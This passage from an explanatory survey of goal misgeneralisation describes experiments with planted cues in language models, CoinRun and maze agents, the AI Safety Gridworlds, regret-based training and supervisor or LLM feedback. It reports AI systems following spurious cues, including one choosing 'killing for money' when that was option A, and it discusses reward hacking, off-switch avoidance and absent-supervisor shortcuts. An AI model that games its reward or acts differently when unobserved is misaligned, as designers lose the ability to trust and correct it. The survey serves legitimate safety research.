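The preference for A also carried over to other subjects. On 50 questions from fields such as biology and logic, runs of Qwen2.5-1.5B trained with the answer always at A chose A 72–80% of the time, compared with 24–32% for runs trained on the shuffled set. The researchers also asked the models to choose between earning money by killing people and earning it through honest work. Qwen2.5-1.5B chose killing in 84% of 50 samples when it was option A and never when it was option B, so it was following the option's position rather than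 a preference for killing. This test used only one prompt, and most of the larger models almost never chose the harmful option.

After another 200 training steps with shuffled answers, Qwen2.5-3B's answers almost always matched its reasoning again, but two of the three Qwen2.5-1.5B runs still chose A on about 84% of the questions from other subjects. A designer who retested a model only on maths could therefore miss this habit.

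### A tag that sets off a web search

In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied a cue that affects how a model reaches its answer rather than which answer it gives. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 500 factual questions and 500 maths problems. The model could use web search, which helps with the factual questions, and a Python interpreter, which helps with the maths. In each training run, every factual question carried the same irrelevant cue. Depending on the run, this was a tag that looked like an entry in a web index, a tag with the word "reference", or an instruction to put the final answer between answer tags.

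In the test, the model received maths problems with and without the cue. The table shows the rate of web searches on two sets of problems:

| Cue | DeepMath, with cue | DeepMath, without | GSM8K, with cue | GSM8K, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web index tag | 22.6% | 2.7% | 40.1% | 0.9% |
| Answer tags | 23.4% | 1.7% | 9.5% | 0.0% |
| Reference tag | 9.5% | 1.8% | 21.3% | 1.2% |

The largest increase was 39.2 percentage points. It hardly affected the model's accuracy, which was 83.0% with the web index tag and 84.4% without it. A designer who looked only at final answers would probably have missed the needless searches.

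This makes it a borderline case of goal misgeneralisation. The reward depended only on the final answer, so a model that searched needlessly before solving the problem still earned full reward. If the designers also wanted to avoid needless searches, the reward was misspecified because it didn't penalise them.

The missing penalty may also explain why counterexamples in training helped less than in CoinRun, where moving the coin in 2% of the levels made the wrong goal much rarer. A CoinRun agent that missed the coin lost the reward, while a needless search usually went unpenalised. When Yang and colleagues also put the answer-tag cue on some maths problems, so that only 80% of the cued questions were factual, the cue still raised the search rate on DeepMath by 11.7 points. The effect disappeared when only 70% were factual. The exact threshold is uncertain because each result comes from a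 single training run.

A cue's meaning also mattered. Tags that suggested programming predicted the need for a search just as reliably as the other tags, but they raised the search rate by at most 3.5 points when the researchers attached them to the factual questions. This resembles the effect of salience in the maze experiments. A tag that looks like part of a web index was probably already associated with searching in the model's pretraining text.

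Tags on the maths problems did not lead to a comparable rise in needless use of Python on factual questions. Yang and colleagues suggest that a model can associate a cue with a tool only once it has learned to use that tool well. During training, accuracy rose from about 45% to 75% on factual questions but hardly changed on the maths problems. The explanation is plausible, but they compared only two tools, which also differ in other ways.

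To remove the habit, they had GPT-5 Nano, a small OpenAI model, judge whether each tool call was necessary, and deducted half a point for each unnecessary one. Searches on maths problems then fell to 0.3% or less, with or without the cue, and overall accuracy on those problems did not drop. The method needs a judge that can recognise a necessary search. Because the penalty applies to all unnecessary searches, the result doesn't show whether the model stopped associating the tag with searching or just learned not to search during maths problems.

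In both training experiments, researchers planted the cues deliberately. Shah and colleagues describe a possible case from ordinary training. OpenAI had trained InstructGPT on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless, but the model gave detailed advice on how to steal from a grocery store. If nearly all its training questions were innocent, "give an informative answer" would have earned as much reward as "give an informative answer unless it does harm". However, OpenAI had told its raters to put helpfulness first, so they may have rewarded harmful answers. One of the model's developers guessed that the ratings had been inconsistent, and Shah and colleagues leave the question open.

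### A key with no door

Langosco and colleagues' agent learned to seek keys because keys opened chests in its training mazes. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* tested whether a key would also distract a language model with no such training. The model was GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. It received the whole grid as text, with instructions to reach the goal square, and chose one move at a time.

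The model had no obvious preference for a place or direction. Rotating or mirroring the grids, or swapping the start and the goal, made no statistically significant difference to its performance. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal in every run.

The researchers then removed the door but left the key, and the model still picked it up in 17% of runs. About 97% of its moves were optimal, but three quarters of the rest went towards the key. In another set of grids, two routes to the goal were equally short and one had a useless key on it. The model picked up the key in 67% of runs. A model with no preference for the key or for either route would do so about half the time.

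The model reached the goal in 71% of runs with the key present and 76% of runs in identical grids without it. With about 100 pairs of runs, this difference could be due to chance, so the evidence that the model prefers the key is stronger than the evidence that the key makes it less likely to reach the goal.

The researchers suggest that the model associates keys with progress because keys are often useful in games, and that the stated goal does not always override this association. Nobody has tested this explanation, and doing so would require changing the model's training data.

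They also tested what the model represented internally. In grids without keys, they recorded its activations before and after it wrote its reasoning, and trained small networks called probes to decode what was in each square. Before the reasoning, the probes identified about 70–75% of squares correctly. They usually located the agent and the goal to within two squares, but were worse at finding walls. Accuracy fell from 75% before the reasoning to 60% after it.

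The model's next move became easier to decode, however. A probe predicted it correctly 41.5% of the time before the model reasoned and 66.5% afterwards, compared with 25% for guessing. Longer plans were hard to decode. The best probe predicted the first five moves correctly in only 7.3% of cases, compared with about 0.1% for guessing.

The decoded maps may help distinguish wrong goals from mistaken perception. On average, 58% of the moves that were mistakes in the real grid would have been optimal in the decoded one, which suggests that the model was often heading for the goal with an inaccurate map. But the figure was highest in fairly open grids, where a mistaken move can fit the decoded map by luck because several moves are often equally good. In the most maze-like grids, it was 37%.

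The probe results don't explain why the model moves toward the key, because the probes had no category for keys. The evidence that the model uses the decoded information is also limited. Mini and colleagues could redirect their maze network by changing one activation, but in GPT-OSS-20B, replacing activations changed the model's move only when the researchers replaced them in all layers at once and at particular points in the text.

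### What the AI Safety Gridworlds can test

The suite that Leike and colleagues published in 2017 has nine small worlds, but most of them are not tests for goal misgeneralisation. In five of them the reward function is deliberately flawed:

| World | Difficulty | Reward function |
|---|---|---|
| Off-switch | A button disables the switch that may stop the agent | Flawed |
| Side effects | The shortest route pushes a box into a corner for good | Flawed |
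| Absent supervisor | A shortcut costs 30 points only when a supervisor is present | Flawed |
| Boat race | Stepping on and off one tile earns as much as doing laps | Flawed |
| Tomato watering | A bucket over the agent's head makes every tomato look watered | Flawed |
| Whisky and gold | Drinking earns 5 points but makes later moves mostly random | Correct |
| Lava world | The gap in the lava moves after training | Correct |
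| Friend or foe | Someone places the reward to help or to hinder the agent | Correct |
| Island navigation | Entering the water ends the episode | Correct |

The lava world is the only one whose layout changes between training and testing, so it comes closest to the cheese maze. But the gap in the lava moves while the goal stays on the same square, so an agent that learned to reach that square would do as well as one that learned to reach the goal. An agent that repeats its old route falls into the lava, which is a capability failure.

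*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* uses text versions of these worlds. Its prompts show the models the grid and the available moves but not the goal, so a model must infer what to do from the symbols. Among models not trained on the task, Qwen3-235B-Thinking did best in the lava world, with an average score of −6.5 (the maximum is about 40). After reinforcement learning with GRPO, all four Qwen2.5 models, from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, did well there. These results show that they learned to get past the lava, but not whether they were following the goal or its location.

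Results from other worlds show that a symbol can easily mislead an observer about a model's goal. In the off-switch world, Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored highly on the hidden measure of safety because it did not avoid the square where it might be stopped. Its reasoning showed that it had taken the letter marking that square for an object to collect. In island navigation, the smaller Qwen2.5 models learned to walk into the water, apparently mistaking it for the goal because both end the episode. They also lost fewer points by ending the episode early than by wandering. They earned little reward even in training, so this was not goal misgeneralisation.

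Stating the goal in the prompt helps, but not always enough. In the boat race, Qwen3-235B-Instruct averaged −9 on the hidden score without a stated goal and 22 when the prompt told it to complete laps. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 48 without a stated goal. Part of the Instruct model's problem was therefore that it lacked information about the designers' goal, which is a different fault from following a cue that training had rewarded.

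### From small models to current ones

The controlled training experiments used models of at most 14 billion parameters and showed no simple effect of size. In Mishra and colleagues' experiment, the larger Qwen2.5 models resisted the habit of choosing A, but Llama 3.1-8B did not. Yang and colleagues found that the model came to rely on a cue only where it had become competent, and they warn that more capable agents may therefore be more vulnerable.

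These findings are compatible. Choosing A replaces solving the problem, so a model that can already solve it gains less from the habit. A needless search is added to the model's ordinary work and has almost no downside, so being good at the task doesn't prevent it. If this explanation is right, a larger model should be less prone to cues that replace a skill it already has, but not necessarily to cues that trigger a skill. Nobody has tested this prediction directly.

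GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025, are the newest models in these experiments, and researchers tested them only for goal drift. A short search found no controlled experiment that separates a cue from reward in a current frontier model, though one may exist. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) illustrates goal misgeneralisation with the agent that ignored the coin, not with a language model.

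Researchers would need access that usually only the developer has to plant a cue in a frontier model's training. Cues in the prompt are much easier to study, because anyone with access to a current model can send it ten sample dialogues with two unknowns each and then ask it for the value of 6 + 2.

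## Training on levels where cue and reward separate

Designers can add training levels where the cue and the reward separate, such as CoinRun levels with the coin moved. This reduces the ambiguity that Friedl and colleagues' lemma depends on. The share of these levels an agent needs varies widely between tasks. In small gridworlds, an adversary that searches for such levels can reduce that share by a factor of thousands.

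### How often and how far

Langosco and colleagues trained CoinRun agents with the coin placed randomly in different shares of the training levels. Random placement in just 2% of levels made agents pursue the wrong goal much less often, and larger shares reduced this further. If these agents trained on the usual 100,000 levels, 2% is about 2,000 levels. Not all of those penalised an agent that ran to the right, because a randomly placed coin sometimes lies on the way to the end. Langosco and colleagues tested no share between zero and 2%, so even fewer levels might have been enough.

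Their maze experiment varied how far from the corner the cheese could be, instead of how often it moved, by placing it within regions from size 1 to size 16. Agents trained with larger regions did better in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere, but they still used the corner as a cue until the region was quite large.

The likely reason is that the cheese moved often but never far. In a 5×5 region, it lies outside the exact corner about 24 times in 25, so training penalises going to the exact corner. But training hardly penalises heading for the top right and looking for the cheese only on arrival, because the cheese is always nearby. In CoinRun, by contrast, a moved coin could be anywhere the agent could reach. In Monster Gridworld, longer episodes helped in a similar way, by letting the agents experience what happens long after the monsters are gone.

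### Three gridworlds

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested much smaller shares in three 13×13 gridworlds, where an agent has up to 128 steps per episode. Instead of a picture, the agent receives separate true-or-false maps for the walls, the mouse and each kind of object. In Cheese on a Dish, the episode ends when the mouse reaches either the cheese or the dish, but only reaching the cheese earns a reward.

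They began with domain randomisation, the standard method, which trains an agent on levels drawn at random from one fixed distribution. The share of distinguishing levels, in which pursuing the proxy goal can cost true reward, ranged from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison. They then tested the agents on distinguishing levels only:

| Gridworld | Usual training level | Distinguishing level | Share that domain randomisation needed |
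|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Cheese in the top left corner | Cheese anywhere | About 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Cheese and dish on one square | Cheese and dish apart | About 1% |
| Keys and Chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | About 10% |

Agents saw many counterexamples even when the share was too small to stop them from following the cue. Based on the settings that Abdel Sadek and colleagues report, an agent in either cheese world trains on about 1.6 million levels. When 1% of levels in Cheese in the Corner had the cheese outside the corner, the mouse saw roughly 16,000 such levels and still learned to go to the corner.

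In Cheese on a Dish, the required share depends strongly on how salient the cue is. To make the dish more salient, Abdel Sadek and colleagues gave the agent six identical maps of the dish's position and only one of the cheese's. When they cut the six maps to one, domain randomisation became fairly robust even at small shares, and each dish map they added made it less robust. The levels and rewards stayed the same. A designer therefore can't rely on a figure such as 2% or 10% from one environment in another, where the cue may be easier or harder to see.

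Longer training helped a little. When distinguishing levels made up 0.1% of training levels in Cheese on a Dish, domain randomisation gradually stopped producing the wrong goal as training continued past the usual 200 million steps. This fits the first theorem, since more training should shrink the shortfall in return that allows a rarely penalised wrong goal to persist. At lower shares, domain randomisation still did worse after 1.5 billion steps than most of the methods described below did after 200 million.

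### Scoring an agent by its worst levels

Domain randomisation maximises average return, so a rare level has little effect on training however badly the agent does in it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose a different objective, minimax expected regret. Regret is again how much less return the agent earns than the best policy, here measured level by level. "Expected" means averaged over chance. In its ideal form, training then works like this:

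1. The agent plays with its current policy.
2. An adversary looks through all the levels that the simulator can produce and picks those in which the agent's regret is highest.
3. The agent trains on those levels until its regret there falls.
4. The adversary looks for new levels in which the agent does badly, and the process repeats until it can't find any.

If G(π; Λ) is the average regret of policy π when levels come from distribution Λ, the objective is

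min_π max_Λ G(π; Λ)

The adversary chooses Λ to maximize the regret, and π is trained to minimize this maximum.

In the earlier example with the cheese in the corner in 99 of every 100 training levels, the corner-seeker's average regret is only 0.01. An adversary would choose only levels with the cheese elsewhere, where the corner-seeker's regret is 1. The same test catches other mice that can do well in training:

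| Mouse | Average regret in training | Regret on the adversary's levels |
|---|---|---|
| Always goes to the corner | 0.01 | 1 |
| Goes to the cheese in the corner, otherwise turns in circles | 0.01 | 1 |
| Fetches moved cheese only from the left half of the maze | 0 | 1 |
| Always goes to the cheese | 0 | 0 |

The third mouse has zero regret in training if the rare levels move the cheese only to the left half. The adversary can expose its failure only if the simulator can also put the cheese somewhere new in the right half. The second mouse has lost an ability rather than learned a wrong goal, but minimax regret penalises both failures equally.

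Regret also helps in judging whether an agent has failed, because it compares the agent's return with the best return possible in that level. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that Langosco and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralisation requires low reward but doesn't formally specify how low. A return of 0 is a serious failure if the mouse could have earned 1, but it is the best possible result if walls surround the cheese.

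The adversary shouldn't simply look for levels in which the agent earns little, because some of those levels are unsolvable. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried such an adversary in Cheese in the Corner, and usually about 80% of the levels it kept were unsolvable, compared with 18% of ordinary training levels. The agents learned too little to do well even with the cheese in the corner. An adversary that maximises regret does not favour unsolvable levels, because no policy could do better on them and their regret is therefore zero.

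### Why low worst-case regret rules out a costly wrong goal

Abdel Sadek and colleagues' second theorem concerns any policy whose worst-case regret is within some small amount ε of the lowest achievable. It states that the policy's average true return in deployment is then within ε of the best possible. The proof has three steps:

1. The adversary may choose any distribution of levels, including the one that the agent will meet in deployment. The agent's regret in deployment therefore can't exceed its worst-case regret.
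2. The lowest achievable worst-case regret is zero. The agent observes which level it is in, so one policy can combine the best behaviour for every level.
3. A policy within ε of that minimum has a worst-case regret of at most ε, so it loses at most ε in deployment.

With ε at 0.01, the corner-seeker passes when training uses average return but misses the minimax regret threshold by 0.99. Any policy that meets this threshold earns at least 0.99 on every level where the best policy earns 1.

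The theorem holds regardless of how common distinguishing levels are in training or deployment. It doesn't refer to a particular proxy goal, so the designers need not know which cue the agent might follow. A mouse may still go to the corner when doing so doesn't reduce its return. The converse of the theorem also holds, so a policy that stays within ε of the best return under every possible distribution of levels must have a worst-case regret within ε of the minimum. A designer who wants protection against every possible shift therefore needs a minimax regret policy, whatever method finds it.

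In practice, the adversary is also imperfect. If training ends with the agent within ε of its best response to the adversary, and the adversary within δ of its best response to the agent, the possible loss in deployment rises to ε + δ. For example, if ε is 0.01 and δ is 0.05, the loss could reach 0.06.

The guarantee can become much weaker when the agent can't see the whole level. Suppose the simulator includes a room with two identical doors. The mouse may open only one, and the cheese is equally likely to be behind either. The best policy for each version of the room earns 1, but a mouse that can't tell them apart earns 0.5 on average. No training can bring its worst-case regret below 0.5. The mouse could then also lose up to 0.5 in ordinary mazes without increasing its worst-case regret, so the guarantee would still hold.

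According to *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024), once the agent's regret has fallen to the bound in every level, the adversary keeps choosing levels where regret can't fall any further, such as the room with two doors, and the agent stops improving elsewhere. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that a refinement of the objective like the one Beukman and colleagues propose would deal with this problem. It doesn't arise in their own three gridworlds, because the agent can see everything in them.

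### Two ways to build the adversary

An adversary cannot check every maze. A 13×13 grid in which each square can be open or a wall has more than 10⁵⁰ layouts, not counting the positions of the mouse and the cheese. Practical methods, from a family called unsupervised environment design, instead store levels in which the agent has done badly.

Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021) introduced robust prioritised level replay in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' version keeps a store of 4,096 levels. On average, the algorithm searches for new levels in two of every three rounds. It draws them from the ordinary training distribution, runs the agent in them without adjusting its network, and estimates the agent's regret. Levels with high estimated regret replace stored levels with lower estimates. In the remaining rounds, the agent trains on stored levels,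 mostly those with the highest estimates, and the algorithm updates the estimates. *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2022) describes this as a random search for high-regret levels.

An earlier version of the algorithm also trained on the new levels, which are random. Jiang and colleagues showed that random levels can draw the agent away from a minimax regret policy, towards one that does well in typical levels and badly in rare ones. If a share p of the training levels comes from the store and the rest are random, they guarantee only that the worst-case regret exceeds the minimum by at most 2(1 − p) times the range of possible returns. With p at one third and returns between 0 and 1, that limit is 4/3, which guarantees nothing because regret can't exceed 1. Training only on stored levels reduces the limit to zero and, in their tests on mazes and car racing,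 also helped agents cope with unfamiliar levels.

Prioritised level replay can only reuse levels that it happens to draw. ACCEL, which Parker-Holder and colleagues introduced in 2022, also creates new levels by editing old ones. After each round of training, it makes 12 small random edits to a copy of each level the agent has just trained on, then stores the copies with the highest estimated regret. In Abdel Sadek and colleagues' main experiments, an edit could, for example, add or remove a wall or move the mouse's starting square, but it couldn't move the cheese. ACCEL could therefore make more mazes with moved cheese only by editing one that had already been drawn.

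### Two ways to estimate regret

Both algorithms need to know how well the best policy would do in a level. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried two answers.

The general method estimates regret by subtracting the agent's current average return in a level from the highest return it has ever earned there. This works in any environment, but only if the agent has done well in the level at least once. If a corner-seeking mouse has never reached the moved cheese, its best and current returns are both 0, so the estimated regret is also 0, just as it would be for an unsolvable maze.

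The exact method calculates the best possible return by solving the level. In the cheese mazes, an algorithm finds the length d of the shortest path to the cheese, which gives a best return of γ^(d−1), where γ is the discount factor of 0.999. For cheese 20 steps away, that is about 0.98, so a mouse that sits in the corner has a regret of about 0.98 even if no mouse has ever reached the cheese. In Keys and Chests, the algorithm compares 21,600 orders of collecting keys and opening chests. Abdel Sadek and colleagues included the exact method to show what a better estimator could achieve, since nobody can solve most realistic environments this way.

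### What the adversaries achieved

In Cheese in the Corner, all four combinations of algorithm and estimator avoided the wrong goal when 1% of training levels were distinguishing levels, a share at which domain randomisation failed. Some combinations also succeeded at lower shares. Prioritised level replay with estimated regret was the weakest combination overall. ACCEL with exact regret was the strongest, and it performed well in all three gridworlds at every positive share tested, down to 0.001%.

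At that share, only about 16 of the roughly 1.6 million new levels that ACCEL draws at random in a 200-million-step run would be distinguishing. ACCEL succeeded because it identified these levels by their high regret, kept them and generated variations of them.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues checked this explanation by recording how often each adversary chose distinguishing levels. The adversaries chose them more often than they occurred in the training distribution, except with estimated regret in Keys and Chests. Results from a weaker version of ACCEL also support the explanation. In this version, the last edit to each level made it distinguishing with the same low probability as in the training distribution, regardless of what it had been before, so most copies of a rare maze became ordinary again. This version did worse than the one that preserved distinguishing levels.

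Each run in the two cheese worlds took 80 minutes with the regret-based methods and 40 with domain randomisation, because under the regret-based methods the agent also plays levels that it doesn't train on. At least in Cheese on a Dish, this extra experience doesn't explain their advantage at the lowest shares, since domain randomisation did worse than most of them even with 7.5 times as many training steps.

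None of these agents reached the ideal described by the theorem. To look for remaining weaknesses, Abdel Sadek and colleagues took one trained agent for each setting and ran it in 122 copies of one maze, each with the cheese on a different square. With better methods and larger shares, the mouse fetched the cheese from more squares. But some agents that fetched it from almost every square still did poorly on a few. An average over random test levels could easily hide these failures.

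### When the adversary chooses the wrong levels

In Keys and Chests, ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than domain randomisation. On a level with 10 keys and 3 chests, the agent rarely earns a high return by luck because there are few chests to find. Its best return so far is therefore well below what the best policy would earn, so the estimate of the level's regret is too low.

Suppose the agent opens an average of two chests in an ordinary level and has opened at most three. Its estimated regret there is 1, ignoring discounting. In a distinguishing level, it has always opened exactly one chest, so its estimated regret is 0. Its true regret there is 2, because a better agent could open all three chests. The adversary will therefore keep the ordinary level and discard the distinguishing one, even though training on it could have corrected the agent.

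Abdel Sadek and colleagues think the biased estimates skewed ACCEL's choice of levels more than prioritised level replay's, because ACCEL can copy levels and so could fill its store with variations on the wrong ones. Domain randomisation doesn't use these estimates, so it keeps presenting distinguishing levels at their original rate. ACCEL did well in the same gridworld when it used exact regret, so the problem was the estimate, not the objective.

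Another way to estimate the best return is to train a second agent and see how much better it does. An earlier method, PAIRED, does this with an adversary that designs levels in which the second agent outperforms the first. Jiang and colleagues found that in car racing, PAIRED often produced simple tracks that happened to suit the second agent. The method could also miss a wrong goal, because two agents with the same network and training may both learn to go to the corner. Their returns would then differ little in levels where the reward is elsewhere.

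Estimating regret is still an open problem in 2026. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, report that existing estimates fail to identify difficult levels and that the problem gets worse as environments grow. They propose a new estimate, Maximised Negative Advantage, and a level generator that gets more frequent feedback on its choices. Together these consistently outperformed earlier methods, especially in larger environments. However, they aimed to train more capable agents, and a level can be difficult for a capable agent without exposing a wrong goal.

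*Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) selects levels by learnability instead of estimated regret, favouring levels that the agent solves sometimes but not reliably. This avoids calculating the best return, but it may not help once the agent has firmly learned the wrong goal. A mouse that always walks past the moved cheese never solves the level, so the level would score no higher than an unsolvable one. Learnability might work early in training, while the mouse still sometimes finds the cheese. Abdel Sadek and colleagues knew of no study that had tested learnability against goal misgeneralisation.

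### Whether the simulator can produce the right levels

The theorem's guarantee applies only to levels that the adversary could have chosen. Abdel Sadek and colleagues explicitly assume that training can include distinguishing levels, though designers needn't know which levels those are. They consider this reasonable because simulators and learned models of the world can generate a very wide range of situations.

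When the share of distinguishing levels was zero, the adversaries in the main experiments had none to find, and every method failed. Abdel Sadek and colleagues then allowed ACCEL's edits to move the cheese to a random square. With either estimator, ACCEL filled its store with distinguishing levels, and the trained agent avoided the wrong goal even though the original training distribution contained no such levels.

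In a world this simple, that success is only weak evidence that an adversary can find unknown cues. A designer who thinks of letting the cheese move could equally use domain randomisation and move it in half the levels. An adversary has a clearer advantage when a simulator has thousands of adjustable features and nobody knows which ones the agent relies on. It cannot help with features the simulator leaves out. In the yellow gem experiment, for example, an adversary that could change only the walls and positions would never have shown the agent a red line.

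Sometimes an agent generalises further than the theorem guarantees. In another version of Cheese in the Corner, the cheese in the rare levels was always within a square region around the corner. Domain randomisation did poorly in the full test at every region size, much as agents kept going to the corner in Langosco and colleagues' maze. The regret-based methods again chose the rare levels more often, and in some cases the mouse learned to fetch cheese from anywhere in the maze. Since these agents never trained with the cheese far from the corner, their success there must have come from how the network generalises.

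### Whether the reward is right in rare levels

The method also assumes that the reward is correct everywhere, including in rare distinguishing levels. This assumption matters more as the adversary's search becomes more effective, because the adversary could make an error in the reward much more harmful. Suppose a programming fault rewards the mouse for running into a certain arrangement of walls, which occurs in one maze in 100,000. Domain randomisation would give the mouse little chance to learn to exploit the fault. But an adversary that calculated regret exactly would detect that the mouse was missing a large reward, fill its store with similar mazes and train the mouse to collect it.

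*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) suggests, as future work, also applying minimax regret to uncertainty about the correlation between the designers' reward function and the true reward. This would mean training a policy whose regret is low for every plausible value of that correlation. An adapted form of prioritised level replay could sample several values and concentrate on the worst, much as it now does with mazes. The main obstacle is estimating how often a policy visits each state, which is easy in a 13×13 maze but hard in a large environment.

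## Methods for when training contains no such levels

If the cheese is in the corner of every level the simulator can produce, a mouse that goes to the corner and a mouse that goes to the cheese earn the same reward. Regret-based training then cannot find a level that distinguishes the two, and the advantage function has no mistakes to weight. The designers have to get the missing information from a source other than the reward, such as a supervisor, a language model or the policy itself.

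### Asking a supervisor for help

An agent could ask a supervisor for help whenever it is in an unfamiliar situation. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tried this in CoinRun in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*. They trained one agent with PPO on levels with the coin at the right-hand end, and another, which acted as the supervisor, on levels with the coin at a random spot. In 1,000 test levels with moved coins, the first agent decided at every step whether to ask for help, and when it asked, the supervisor chose that move.

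The simplest trigger for asking for help is the agent's own uncertainty. The agent can ask when the probability of its most probable move falls below a threshold. The researchers tried five rules of this kind and took the thresholds from the agent's behaviour in training. At the 20th percentile, for example, the agent asks if its top probability is lower than it was in 80% of its training steps.

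The agent reached the coin more often with each of the five rules than without help. But it mostly asked for help at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin, and rarely when it met the coin. Asking at random moments worked significantly better than all five rules. Trinh and colleagues suspect that random requests often came early enough for the supervisor to steer the agent to the coin.

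The number of requests helps explain why the rules did badly. The 20th-percentile rule was set to trigger in 20% of training steps. It triggered in almost exactly 20% of test steps too, and the other thresholds matched just as closely. Overall, the policy was about as certain in the levels where it failed as in those where it succeeded. Its probabilities measure how strongly it favors one move over the others, and an agent that has learned to move right strongly favors that move even when the coin is behind it. It stops having a clear favorite only at the wall, because all its successful training episodes ended there.

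The researchers then looked for unusual observations instead of uncertain moves. They used Deep-SVDD, which trains a network to map familiar observations into as small a sphere as possible and scores a new observation by its distance from the centre. Given screen images, it barely did better than the uncertainty rules, perhaps because a coin takes up so few pixels. Given the agent's internal features, it did better, but only about as well as asking at random. Its requests did not coincide with the appearance of the coin.

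To see how well asking could work, they trained two controllers on the test levels themselves. At each step, a controller chose whether the agent or the supervisor would move. Designers without such levels could not do this, but it gives a standard for comparison. Both controllers did much better than every other method, and better than the supervisor alone. They asked for help in different places:

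| What the controller observes | Requests with the coin present | Requests with the coin absent |
|---|---|---|
| The screen image | 11.4% of steps | 0% of steps |
| The agent's internal features | 6.1% of steps | 13.4% of steps |

The second controller tended to ask near ledges, where many of the coins lay. Trinh and colleagues take this as a sign that the agent's network does not represent the coin at all. Their evidence comes from one layer near the network's output, so it doesn't fully support that conclusion. Earlier layers may still contain some information about the coin, and Langosco and colleagues' agent did slightly better with a visible coin than their blind baseline. But if the features that determine the agent's moves contain little about the coin, no rule based on those features can reliably react to it.

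Asking for help also takes a supervisor's time. The researchers left this out of the reward because the value of that time varies so much, and instead compared methods at equal rates of asking. The coin is worth 10 points, so if each request subtracted half a point and the agent made ten requests per level, asking would increase the total reward only if it raised the chance of success by more than 50 percentage points. The agent also did not learn from the supervisor's moves, so it would need the same help in the next level.

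### Asking which goal was meant

An agent would need less help if it could ask about the goal instead of the next move. Concept extrapolation, an approach developed by Stuart Armstrong, can be used this way. The agent keeps several reward functions that all fit its training data and compares them in each new situation. If they give different rewards, it can ask a person which one is right or look for actions that score well under all of them.

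A mouse that kept both "reach the cheese" and "reach the corner" as possible goals could detect the conflict before moving if the cheese was somewhere other than the corner. It could then ask the designers which goal they intended, and one answer would be enough for every later maze. If the episode didn't end when the mouse reached the first goal, it could also collect the cheese and then walk to the corner.

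In 2023, Armstrong and several co-authors reported that an agent built on this idea had solved the CoinRun task without any new reward information from the test levels. If the agent isn't told which goal is right, and no single route satisfies both, its choice has to depend on an assumption in the method. That assumption may work for coins and walls but fail in other tasks.

The true goal also has to be among the candidates. Many reward functions fit a set of mazes with the cheese in the corner, and a learner can keep only a few of them. It may also lack the features to express the right one. If CoinRun training leaves the coin largely out of an agent's features, "reach the coin" won't appear among goals built from those features, and the agent will find no disagreement between candidates to ask about.

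### Feedback from a language model

A language model can often guess from a description of the task that the designers want the cheese and don't care about the corner. Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, tried to pass this knowledge to an agent in Procgen's Maze. They used GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model that much stronger ones have since replaced, and proceeded as follows:

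1. They trained the mouse for two thirds of its 75 million steps, with the cheese always inside a region in the upper right corner.
2. They gave GPT-4 text versions of 300 runs and asked how the mouse might fail elsewhere. In 80% of queries, it pointed out that the cheese could not be told apart from its location.
3. They ran the mouse in mazes with the cheese anywhere, recorded 158 runs, and had GPT-4 choose the better run in each of 1,800 pairs.
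4. They trained a reward model on these choices.
5. They finished the mouse's training in the original mazes, with the reward model in place of the original reward.

The reward model gives each step a score and adds up the scores in a run. If two runs have totals A and B, it predicts that GPT-4 will prefer the first with probability e^A/(e^A + e^B). With totals of 2 and 0, for example, this probability is 88%. GPT-4 slightly favoured the run shown second, choosing it in 56% of pairs, so the researchers asked about every pair in both orders and averaged the answers.

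GPT-4 could do this without being good at solving mazes. It solved only 10% of 50 mazes, all of which took three moves or fewer, but it correctly judged whether a given path reached the cheese in 77% of 100 cases, compared with about 50% expected from guessing.

The researchers tested regions from size 1 to size 10. The feedback helped the mouse in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere when the training region was size 2 to 7 or size 9, with the largest gain at size 4. It made no difference at size 1, where the cheese was always in the corner during training.

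A better language model would not fix this. GPT-4 compared runs in mazes where the cheese had been moved, but the mouse finished its training in mazes where the cheese was always in the corner. In those mazes, a reward model that rewards reaching the cheese gives a run the same score as one that rewards reaching the corner, so GPT-4's information about the goal could not affect the policy. The researchers could run the mouse in mazes with moved cheese, so they could also have trained it there with the learned reward, but they ruled this out by assuming that designers may be unable to change the training environment.

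The gains at larger sizes are harder to interpret. Nait El Barj and Sautory attribute them to a penalty in the learned reward for going to the corner when the cheese is elsewhere. But the original reward also gives nothing for an empty corner, so the learned reward would have to discourage the detour more strongly than the original does. They describe only one agent trained with each method and don't report how much results vary across random seeds. A gain at size 9 but not at size 8 or 10 suggests that chance played some part.

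### Stating the goal in words

Designers could also put the goal in the agent's input. In 2023, Starace proposed countering goal misgeneralisation with natural-language instructions. A mouse that receives the words "fetch the cheese" at least has information that distinguishes the cheese from the corner.

An agent that is given an instruction may not use it. A network trained from scratch with the same instruction in every episode loses no reward by ignoring it. Varying the instruction doesn't fix this if the cheese is always in the corner, because a mouse can obey both "fetch the cheese" and "go to the corner" by walking to the corner. The agent has to learn what the words mean from another source, such as other tasks in which the named objects appear in different places, or the text on which a language model was trained.

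Language models already have that background, and stating the goal helped Qwen3-235B-Instruct in the boat race. But GPT-OSS-20B still favoured the route with the useless key when its prompt named the goal square. An instruction can therefore make clear which goal the designers meant without ensuring that the agent pursues it.

### Reading the policy before the test

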